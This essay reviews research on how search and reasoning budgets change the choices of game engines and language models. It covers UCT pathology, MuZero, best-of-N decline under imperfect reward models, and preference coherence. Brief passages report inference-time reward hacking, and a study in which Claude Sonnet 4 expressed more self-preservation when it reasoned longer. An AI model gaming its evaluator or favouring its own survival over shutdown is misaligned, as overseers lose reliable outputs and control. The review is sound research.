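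To see whether real games have such high critical rates, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled about 20,000 chess positions for each of several conditions and measured what fraction of alternative moves changed the winner. In 40% to 50% of the positions, the rate was above 0.9. By ply 36, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These results make the model more plausible, but they don't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess. The measurement ignores draws and counts a tiny advantage as a win, and the artificial game has a constant critical rate, while the rate in chess varies. The paper leaves open whether the pathology occurs in real domains.

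### Why a good move stops standing out

The cause is the structure of the tree. With b moves per position, a winning position passes its value on to an average share

k = 1 − γ + γ/b

of the positions that follow, while a losing position passes its value on to all of them. As a result, each extra ply multiplies the difference between any two branches by k. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, k is 1/2, so the difference halves each time.

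In that game, the position right after the good move is a win and the one after the bad move is a loss. One ply later, all positions after the good move are wins, compared with half of those after the bad move. After two plies the shares are 50% and 25%, and after three they are 75% and 62.5%. Both branches approach the same alternating pattern. For a position that the player to move can win, the share of wins for that player 2d plies later is

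(1 + k^(2d+1)) / (1 + k).

The formula printed in the paper has a small error, since it gives a share of 1.5 at depth 0 when k is 1/2, but its limit of 1/(1 + k) is correct.

UCT averages over all the positions it has scored, and most of them lie near the bottom of the tree. Suppose it has filled the tree evenly in the two-move game, and the evaluator gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each level has twice as many positions as the one above but half the difference in win rate between the two moves, so each level gives the good move exactly one extra win.

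| Positions scored per move | Extra wins after the good move | Difference in averages | Standard deviation of the error in that difference | Chance of choosing the good move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.11 | over 99.9% |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 | 87% |
| 65,535 | 16 | 0.00024 | 0.0011 | 59% |

More search does reduce the random error, but it reduces the difference between the moves much faster.

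This calculation assumes a tree that grows evenly, whereas UCT normally spends more of its visits on better moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, even with a perfect evaluator, UCT behaves pathologically with a budget of N nodes if its exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 log N)). For 10,000 nodes and scores between 0 and 1, the constant would have to be at least about 233,000. Nobody would choose such a value, but much smaller constants often caused pathological behavior in the experiments.

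In Coquelin and Munos's tree, UCT explores too little and overlooks the best ending for an extremely long time. Raising the exploration constant to prevent this can cause the opposite problem.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem still applies, because it describes what happens as the budget grows without limit. A game with two moves per position and 50 plies has about 10^15 possible endings, and a budget of 100,000 nodes can explore only a tiny fraction of them. UCT could make the right choice at 100 nodes, the wrong one at 100,000 and the right one again at some enormous budget. UCT converged quickly in Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments, but the winner in those games depended on a sum over all the moves, so nearby positions tended to have similar values. That similarity also protects minimax from getting worse with more search.

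### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero knows the rules of its games, so it can work out exactly which position follows a move. MuZero, its successor, has to learn a model that predicts the rewards and consequences of its actions. Its search can therefore go wrong because of errors in either the predictions or the scores.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero agents on games and simulated control tasks, then changed the search budget without further training. Full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that acted on the network's move probabilities without searching. But at 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget of 10 to 50. More search helped slightly in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and in the box-pushing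 puzzle Sokoban. It hurt in Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man, and had no overall effect elsewhere.

Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator helped in most tasks, so errors in the model's predictions explain part of the problem. Even with the simulator, extra search typically added only about 2 points. In Minipacman mazes unlike those used in training, performance dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model and began to fall at 3,125 with the simulator. The simulator's predictions are exact, so the decline at 3,125 must come from the network's scores and move probabilities.

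The clearest failure came when Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which expands all moves regardless of their prior. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, five steps are enough to try every available move and take the one with the highest score, but the agent did much worse this way than when it followed the prior without searching. The researchers suggest the evaluator makes larger errors on moves the agent rarely plays, so a search that tries every move is likely to find one with an inflated score.

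He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured a similar weakness in the learned model. They compared its predicted rewards with the true ones for every short sequence of actions in two control tasks and the video game Breakout. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They also had the agent search with equal priors for all actions and with simulated continuations in place of the evaluator's scores. This failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a landing task. With the learned prior, extra simulations improved play, but in Breakout the search never beat the prior alone.

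The prior can hold a program to an inferior move at small budgets, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among actions for which the predictions are fairly accurate. Its influence weakens as simulations accumulate, so a larger budget gives more weight to scores for unfamiliar actions, where errors are larger. This may partly explain the decline at 625 simulations, although neither MuZero study tests this directly.

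### The optimizer's curse

Errors also matter more when an agent compares more options. Suppose all options are equally good, each score is the true value plus a normally distributed random error, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. On average, that score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with 10, and 2.51 with 100. The highest estimate tends to be an overestimate even if each estimate is unbiased, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

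The curse makes an agent overconfident, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent's choices worse. Suppose the options' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-scoring of 10 options is then 1.09 standard deviations better than average, and the best-scoring of 100 is 1.77 better. In each case, the score overstates the option's value by the same amount. The agent with 100 options therefore overestimates its choice by more than the agent with 10, yet it gets a better option. A rising score is not evidence that a longer search has improved or harmed the choice.

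More search does harm when the errors are larger for bad options than for good ones. Best-of-N sampling with language models provides a simple test. A model writes N answers to a question, where N is the budget, a learned evaluator called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both follow normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

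n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000. So a modest change in the evaluator can move the turning point from a commonly used budget to one that few would reach.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a decline were common. They built a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With a reward model that was especially prone to the decline, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples.

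### Learned scorers under heavy search

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline using a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 answers per question.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

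One long, step-by-step answer was wrong but scored higher than 99.8% of the others, while a short correct answer to another question ranked 976th out of 1,000. The system will seldom draw an answer that is both wrong and so highly rated when it takes only a handful of samples, but it has many more chances to do so when it takes 512.

The reward model is fixed, so it ranks any two written answers in the same order at every N, but the planner gives it a different set of answers to rank as N changes. If we treat the possible results, such as 45 or 100, as the options, the system may choose the right result with 8 samples and a wrong one with 512. The reward model's fixed ranking of written answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system ranks results in a fixed order.

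Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers, and its prediction error sets the penalty. On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%. On BBH-Hard, accuracy with the penalty was 11.0%, compared with 22.1% from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer.

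More search does not always make choices worse when the evaluator is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N. When the ranking has errors, quality can take four courses as selection becomes stronger, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Measuring quality at two budgets is therefore not enough to tell which course a system is on.

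Some systems use a learned verifier to choose among partial solutions as the model writes them, which is closer to a tree search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), this method started more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling in some tests, but improved more slowly as the number of samples grew and eventually fell behind. The effect was stronger on difficult problems and on those unlike the verifier's training data. This is a weaker result than Yu and colleagues', because a method can fall behind another while still improving. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that extra computation can make results worse when a search aggressively maximizes noisy verifier scores, and that sampling-based methods are steadier.

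### Where more search helps

More search improves decisions in most domains researchers have tested, at least over the budgets people normally use. Deeper search, made possible by faster hardware, was a major reason for the chess computer Deep Blue's success. MuZero's developers found that extra simulations helped in Go, a result Hamrick and colleagues did not retest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats extra computation at the time of use as one of two main ways to improve a deployed system, alongside further learning.

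Learned verifiers can help as well. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studies agents that use tools to search for answers to hard questions. Adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than giving more compute to the search agent alone. For one model, K2, running the verifier longer raised accuracy from 10% to 20%. According to the paper, this is because checking an answer is easier than finding one in such tasks. That is probably also why the verifier's errors do less damage there.

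Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's performance against the budget before relying on it. Such a plot can justify trusting the larger budget on average, but it can't show whether a particular reversal is an improvement. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% because the longer search corrects 15% of decisions and turns another 5% from right to wrong. A quarter of the changes between right and wrong are then for the worse, and the agent's own scores may not reveal which ones.

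The plot also requires a standard of correctness that is independent of the evaluator, such as the result of a chess game or the answer to a mathematics problem. There may be no such standard for choosing between two holiday plans or two drafts of a letter. Without one, a researcher who sees the agent's choice change with the budget cannot check whether the later choice is better.

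## What happens to language models' choices when they think longer

A language model asked which of two policies is better, or how much risk to take with savings, can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. Several studies from 2026 compare the two. Most measure how orderly a model's choices are at each setting, rather than whether it makes the same choices at both.

### How written reasoning differs from search

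A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. Everything it has written so far is part of the input to the next step. Reasoning can therefore change the model's choice by changing its input, whereas extra search in AlphaZero gives the evaluator more positions to score.

Written reasoning can still look like a search. A model may propose an option, follow its consequences, find a problem and turn to another option. But the same network proposes and judges the options, so the process doesn't need a separate evaluator, as best-of-N sampling does. It also doesn't give researchers a running score for each option like the ones Regan read from Stockfish.

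The budget is also harder to control. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort. The setting affected length more on problems that needed longer reasoning, but still much less than the kind of problem did. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how long the reasoning can be, and that training determines how much of that allowance a model uses. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length of reasoning they got.

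If a model makes the same choice at low and high effort settings, it may have done the same amount of thinking both times. To learn about its preferences from the comparison, a researcher also has to check how many reasoning tokens it used at each setting.

### How early a model settles on an answer

A researcher can still track a model's choice during a single run by stopping the reasoning and forcing an answer. Wu and colleagues did this at a few points to measure accuracy. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did it before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence. They tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, search tasks and tasks that required choosing one tool from a list.

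Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, changed its answer at some point in only 32% of cases, so its answer with no reasoning and its answer after full reasoning differed in at most that many. After its last change of answer, it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. Tool choices hardly ever changed.

On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models also made about three brief switches per run, leaving an answer for up to three sentences and then returning to it. DarkThought similarly returned to a chess move it had dropped. If one budget ended during such a switch and another ended before or after it, the two would produce a reversal, even though the model returns to its original answer.

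A model's choice can sometimes be predicted before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two open models to predict whether they would call a tool. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the classifier could tell which was which more than 90% of the time, using activations from before the first reasoning token. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. The mismatches may be classifier errors rather than changes in the model's choice.

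The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest push changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play the song, but with the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent argument for a choice that has another cause. Because the push continued while the model was reasoning, the experiment doesn't show that the state before reasoning determines the decision by itself.

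These two studies tested models on questions with correct answers and on decisions about tools. A model may settle on an answer later, or not at all, when it chooses between two outcomes that are good in different ways.

### Coherence with reasoning off and on

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested preferences about the state of the world. They took statements that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had used in 2025 to argue that language models have coherent values, and turned each into a ladder of seven versions. One property, such as the depth of a recession, improves at each step, with the original statement in the middle. After checks by people and by another model, 100 ladders remained.

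The models compared every step of each ladder with 30 other statements. They made each comparison 20 times, half of them with the two options in reverse order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step. If a model values the property, the win rate should never fall from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues call the share of curves that pass this test strict monotonicity. If a model usually chooses step 4 over a statement X, but X over step 5, the curve for X fails. If the model also prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, its choices form a cycle.

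| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made the three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent by this measure, made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and made GLM less coherent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 94% of the time at both reasoning settings, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better.

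A curve fails the test if it has a single small dip, even if the rest of it rises steeply, but a completely flat curve passes, such as when a model chooses X over all seven steps. Ajayi and colleagues also ran a statistical test for a rising trend, which a flat curve does not pass. The share of curves with a significant trend fell when they turned reasoning on, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano, from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini and from 77.2% to 66.3% for GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from flatter curves, where the property has less effect on the model's choices.

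When reasoning was on, the prompt also included an instruction to take time and reason through the question, so the results combine the effects of the setting and the instruction. The benefit varied by subject. For GPT-5.4, the share of passing curves rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Religion had only one ladder, so that increase is one curve out of 30.

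A model can be coherent within each reasoning setting and still prefer different things in each. Suppose that it chooses X over all seven steps of a ladder with reasoning off, and chooses all seven steps over X with reasoning on. Both curves are flat and pass the coherence test with a perfect score, even though the model has reversed all seven choices.

Nano's share of passing curves rose by 32.9 percentage points, so at least 987 of its 3,000 curves must differ between the settings. But a curve can go from failing to passing after a tiny change in one win rate, without changing which statement the model usually chooses. The number of reversals could be far below 987 or far above it.

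### Attitudes to risk

A fitted utility function makes two settings easier to compare, because it predicts particular choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They fitted the function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where β measures aversion to risk. In their main experiment the models had to answer with a single token. As a check, the researchers also let four small open models explain their reasoning first.

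| Model | β without reasoning | β with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning made two of the models less averse to risk and two more averse, and changes of this size can reverse choices. For example, suppose a safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The safe one ranks higher under the formula only if β is above 0.0076. Llama and Ministral would choose the safe portfolio without reasoning and the risky one with it, while Gemma would choose the safe one both times and Qwen the risky one. These are predictions from the fitted function, not recorded choices, but they come closer to showing a reversal than any coherence score does. If the function fits well, Llama has a different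 ordering at each setting, like the agent in the four-option example.

The order of the options also influenced the choice, and reasoning strengthened this effect. Buchanan and Foster estimate how many percentage points of extra return would raise an option's score as much as being listed first does. For Llama, this rises from about 4.5 points without reasoning to 14.4 with it, for Ministral from 3.9 to 6.4, and for Gemma from 2.9 to 8.2. For Qwen, a 1.0-point advantage for the first option becomes a 1.9-point advantage for the second. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

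### When a model chooses a letter

Position bias can also make a model appear to have no preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, including conflicts between honesty and diplomacy and between loyalty and fairness. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with the letter A or B, and the researchers swapped the two sides' letters in half of the runs. A model that always answers B therefore appears to choose each side half the time, as would a model with no preference between them. Won and colleagues call a model position-locked on a dilemma if it mostly gives the same letter in both arrangements.

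With the programming interface unchanged, Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on seven of the 18 dilemmas with reasoning off and four with it on, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from five to three. These changes are small, since a model that answered at random would look locked on about six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from all 18 to four, but the researchers also changed the software they used to access it.

Buchanan and Foster found the opposite direction, in different models and on different questions. Either way, position bias complicates the search for reversals. If a model keeps choosing the same letter at a small budget and favours honesty at a large one, its small-budget answers reveal no preference about honesty, so it hasn't moved from indifference to a preference for honesty.

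### Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels

Won and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 on the same dilemmas at all five effort levels. They measured how one-sided its choices were, on a scale from 0 (each side half the time) to 1 (always the same side).

| Effort | Answers with any reasoning, out of 720 | Average one-sidedness | Dilemmas with position lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.947 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.961 | 0 |
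| High | 24 | 0.956 | 1 |
| Extra high | 81 | 0.925 | 0 |
| Max | 157 | 0.936 | 0 |

Opus 5 chose firmly at every effort level, but the one-sidedness score doesn't show which side it chose. A model that always picked honesty at low effort and always picked diplomacy at max effort would score 1 both times. The published counts give some evidence about whether Opus 5 switched sides. The researchers labeled one side of each dilemma as the first, and the overall split between first and second sides stayed nearly constant, with the smaller share between 33% and 37% at every level. A complete reversal on one dilemma would move that share by 5.6 points, so if Opus 5 reversed several of its choices, the reversals must have nearly cancelled out.

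But the sweep is a weak test of what thinking does, because it mostly compares immediate answers with other immediate answers. The model never reasoned before answering at low and medium effort, and even at max effort it answered without reasoning 78% of the time. In a separate batch with Korean prompts and an explicit request for thinking, the same model reasoned in 492 of 720 answers. Its one-sidedness was lower there, at 0.83, but the language had also changed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

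A direct test for reversals would compare the favoured side of each dilemma across effort levels. Won and colleagues made this comparison for two other changes. When they used Opus 4.8 through the API instead of a subscription client, with reasoning off in both cases, the favoured side changed on four of the 18 dilemmas. Translating the prompts from Korean to English changed it on two to six dilemmas in each of eight models. Some of these dilemmas were close to evenly split, so chance could explain part of the change. Even so, a reversal between effort levels would be weak evidence of an effect of effort if the software or the wording had also changed.

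### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

A year earlier, Gema and colleagues had studied how answers change with reasoning length, in models that have since been replaced. In one set-up, they varied how much reasoning they asked for. In the other, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

When asked about its own survival, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The pattern differed between models, so the result does not support a general rule that more thinking makes a model care more about survival. What a model writes about being turned off may also differ from what it would do.

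Tests on questions with correct answers suggest one way extra reasoning can shift a choice. A typical question told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. Longer reasoning could similarly give more weight to a striking but unimportant detail in a question about preferences.

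In the second set-up, with five irrelevant statements, the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek R1, fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The long reasoning may have caused the mistakes, or the model may have reasoned for longer on the runs it was already likely to get wrong. R1's accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers varied the budget themselves.

### Deadlines and late answers

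In all these experiments the model could finish its answer. In practice a system may have to act by a fixed time, and longer reasoning can then change the action by making the answer late. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied this in a simulated laboratory where a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer misses the deadline, the system rejects the sample.

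One sample had a 99.98% probability of being good. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected it when answering directly and accepted it when reasoning first. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the acceptance came too late, so the system rejected the sample. With a deadline of 60 seconds, a newly generated acceptance arrived in time, so the system accepted it. The system's action changed with the deadline even though the model's answer after reasoning stayed the same.

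The researchers can calculate the best answer in these tasks, so the change from rejecting to accepting is a correction, not just a change of taste. In a study of 1,200 decisions that ignored the deadline, reasoning reduced the average loss from wrong decisions from 0.268 to 0.057, on a scale where wrongly accepting a bad sample costs about 1. The researchers detected no further improvement at medium or high effort. Much of the gain came from noticing that no time was left for another measurement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already did well without reasoning, and the researchers detected no gain from adding it.

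In a further 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, Haiku's late answers would have improved on automatic rejection by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.05 for answers that arrived in time. The model tended to think longest when its answer made the most difference.

Other people's requests can delay a language model's answer past a deadline, and so change what the system does even when the menu, the model and the deadline are the same. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. With eight simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers with reasoning met the deadline, compared with 1.4% with 56 requests.

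## Five readings of "one preference ordering"

In the four-option example, the agent ranks the options A, B, C, D at the small budget and C, B, A, D at the large one. One could still say that it has one preference ordering, but that claim can mean at least five things, and the example fits some much better than others.

### Agreement at every budget

On the most cautious reading, the agent prefers one option to another only if it chooses that way at every budget. In the example, it chooses A, B and C over D at both budgets, but every pairwise choice among A, B and C reverses between the small budget and the large one. The shared ranking therefore puts A, B and C above D but doesn't rank them against each other.

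The shared ranking leaves A and B unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, a slightly better version of A would beat B. But if A's score rises by 0.05 at both budgets, the agent still chooses A at the small budget (0.65 to 0.50) and B at the large one (0.50 to 0.45). The shared ranking is transitive but incomplete, so it is not a preference ordering in the usual sense.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this idea for people whose choices depend on things like a default option or how the alternatives are presented. They call these circumstances ancillary conditions, which are much the same as Salant and Rubinstein's frames. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if, under every ancillary condition, the person never picks y from a menu that contains x. In chess, a compute budget fits the idea of an ancillary condition well, because the board and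 the rules already contain all the relevant information and a longer search only works out what follows from it.

If every menu can occur at every budget, and the agent maximizes some utility function at each budget, this relation amounts to unanimity among imaginary "selves", one per budget. It is then transitive, because each self has an ordering. Without an ordering at each budget, transitivity can fail. The search with 30 simulations chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose it picks A when all three are on the menu. It has then picked each of A and C when the other was available, so it chooses neither unambiguously over the other. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but A does not rank above C.

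This relation removes the cycle, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that it never contains one if the agent makes a choice from every finite menu. In a cycle, every option would have another unambiguously above it, so the agent could never choose anything from the menu that contains them all. They also prove that this relation ranks more pairs than any other that never overrules an actual choice. Whether someone could exploit an agent with gaps in its ranking depends on how it chooses among the unranked options.

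The weakness of this reading is that each additional budget can only remove rankings. A single very shallow search is enough to leave a winning move and a blunder unranked. Chance is an even bigger problem. A program that picks the better of two options in 76% of its runs picks the worse one in the other 24%, so it never chooses either unambiguously.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst "prune" conditions that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but only with a justification. They discuss a person who chooses x over y at the moment of consumption but y over x beforehand. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the later one because the person properly appreciates the reward only then. The choices alone can't show who is right. Similarly, a search-based agent's choices can't show whether to prune the one-second search or the one-minute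 search, since longer searches sometimes make decisions worse.

### The limit of unlimited search

Someone who trusts longer searches can say that the agent prefers x to y if there is some budget above which it always chooses x over y. To find these preferences, they can ignore budgets below a threshold, keep the rankings that the remaining budgets share, and then keep raising the threshold. Each increase leaves fewer budgets that have to agree, so it can only add rankings.

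The example covers only two budgets, so it doesn't determine this ordering. If the large-budget ranking holds at all larger budgets, the ordering is C, B, A, D. But an even longer search could rank A first again.

The limit is well defined for finite problems with known final values. In a finite game, a minimax search that reaches the end of every line needs no evaluator, and it finds whether each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss. These results give a complete and transitive ordering with at most three levels. But this ordering ties all the moves in a lost position, while a real program searching to a practical depth would score some of them well above others.

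The limit can also be very different from anything the program does. On the tree that Coquelin and Munos constructed, UCT would prefer to continue to the last step with enough compute, but it stops at the first step at every budget a computer could have. Saying that it "really" prefers to continue attributes to it a preference it will never act on.

In other systems, more search never replaces the evaluator's scores with true outcomes. A best-of-N system samples more answers as N grows, but the reward model still scores them. If there is a maximum answer length, the system converges on whichever possible answer has the highest score, even if that answer is wrong. The system still has a limiting preference, but unlimited search does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

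A limit may also fail to exist because the rankings keep flipping, as they did for moves L and R at odd and even depths. This can happen even when the scores converge. Suppose B always scores 0.50, while A scores 0.50 + 0.10/n at even depths n and 0.50 − 0.10/n at odd depths. A's score approaches 0.50, but the agent's preference keeps alternating between A and B as depth increases. Ranking the options by their limiting scores would produce a tie, although the agent isn't indifferent at any depth. The flipping has to stop in a finite game once the search reaches the end, but it may never stop in a task with no fixed end.

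### One goal pursued with limited computation

An agent with a single ordering of outcomes could still choose differently as its compute budget changes, because it needs computation to find out which option leads to which outcome. Jacob and colleagues built their latent inference budget model on this assumption. The budget is "latent" because an observer can't see it and has to infer both it and the goal from the agent's behavior.

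Their agent that heads for the orange star in one maze, but settles for the blue one where the orange is harder to find, could not be a perfect planner, whatever value it put on each star. The usual way to model imperfect choice, the Boltzmann model, can't explain the switch either. It gives each action a a probability proportional to

exp(β × R(a)),

where R(a) is the action's true value and β controls the noise. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at high β the agent nearly always takes the best one. The best routes in the two mazes are equally good, so the model predicts the same behavior in both. It has no place for the difficulty of finding a route.

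Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a search that stops early. In a situation s, the probability of action a is

P(a) = Σ p(b) × π(a | s, R, b),

where the sum runs over the possible budgets b, and p(b) is the probability that the agent has budget b. R stands for its rewards, and π is the probability that a search with that budget and those rewards leads to a. The observer looks for the rewards and budget probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely. An anytime algorithm keeps this fast, because one run supplies every term in the sum.

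They first tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. An agent estimates the value of a position s as

V(s) = Σ Rᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢRᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is the reward at exit i, and dᵢ is its distance in grid steps, ignoring walls. The agent looks b moves ahead and gives each available action a score Q, the highest V it can reach by starting with that action. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^Q. The researchers generated routes for agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves and tested how well several models predicted actions in new positions.

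| Model | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 0 | 5% |
| Fixed budget of 20 | 16% |
| Boltzmann noise | 20% |
| Inferred budgets | 44% |

The latent budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the noise levels inferred by the Boltzmann model did not differ significantly between the agents. But Jacob and colleagues had built the single goal into these agents, since all five had fixed rewards and used the same search that the model assumes. The test shows that an observer can recover hidden budgets if this reading is true, but it does not show that the reading is true of any other agent. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, although some errors must come from the random draw of actions. The goal, which matters most for this reading, was therefore harder to recover than the budget.

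The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. The latent budget model predicted human chess moves correctly 44.17% of the time, compared with 43.77% for a model that varied the search's exploration constant instead of its length. The inferred budgets made sense, since they were larger for stronger players and slower games. In a game where people describe colors to a partner, the latent budget model did slightly better than the noise model with rounds grouped by player skill, and slightly worse with rounds grouped by difficulty.

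Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use a similar model in which the agent draws a new random budget each time it plans. It searches until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. In one case, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without collecting the other keys it needs. It can then never reach the gem, but the observing program still infers that the gem was its goal. A model that assumes goals are achievable would have difficulty inferring this goal.

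Later work has extended the approach. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how to choose test environments that reveal as much as possible about the hidden limits on an agent's planning.

In the four-option example, the agent may want C most and misjudge it at the small budget. It may instead want A most and be misled by the longer search, or want B most, in which case both searches are wrong. Identifying the agent's goal from the scores in the table requires also knowing how the planner errs. Whether behavior alone could ever provide that knowledge is a separate question.

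This reading works best when something outside the search fixes the goal, as the rules of chess do. The goal is much less clear when reasoning lowers Llama's estimated aversion to risk. The longer reasoning may serve the same goal better, or it may have changed the goal.

### A stable ordering observed through noise

Economists often explain inconsistent choices with a random utility model. Each option x has a fixed utility u(x), but at the moment of choice the person acts on u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a random error that averages zero. The person chooses x over y with probability

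p(x, y) = Prob[u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y)].

The utilities give a complete and transitive ordering, and the errors account for any departures from it.

The four-option example fits this model if an observer doesn't know the budgets. Suppose each budget applies to half of the decisions. The average scores are 0.50 for A, B and C and 0.25 for D, so these can serve as the utilities. A's error is +0.10 in one half of the decisions and −0.10 in the other, C's is the reverse, and B's is always zero. The model then reproduces every choice, including the agent never taking B from the full menu.

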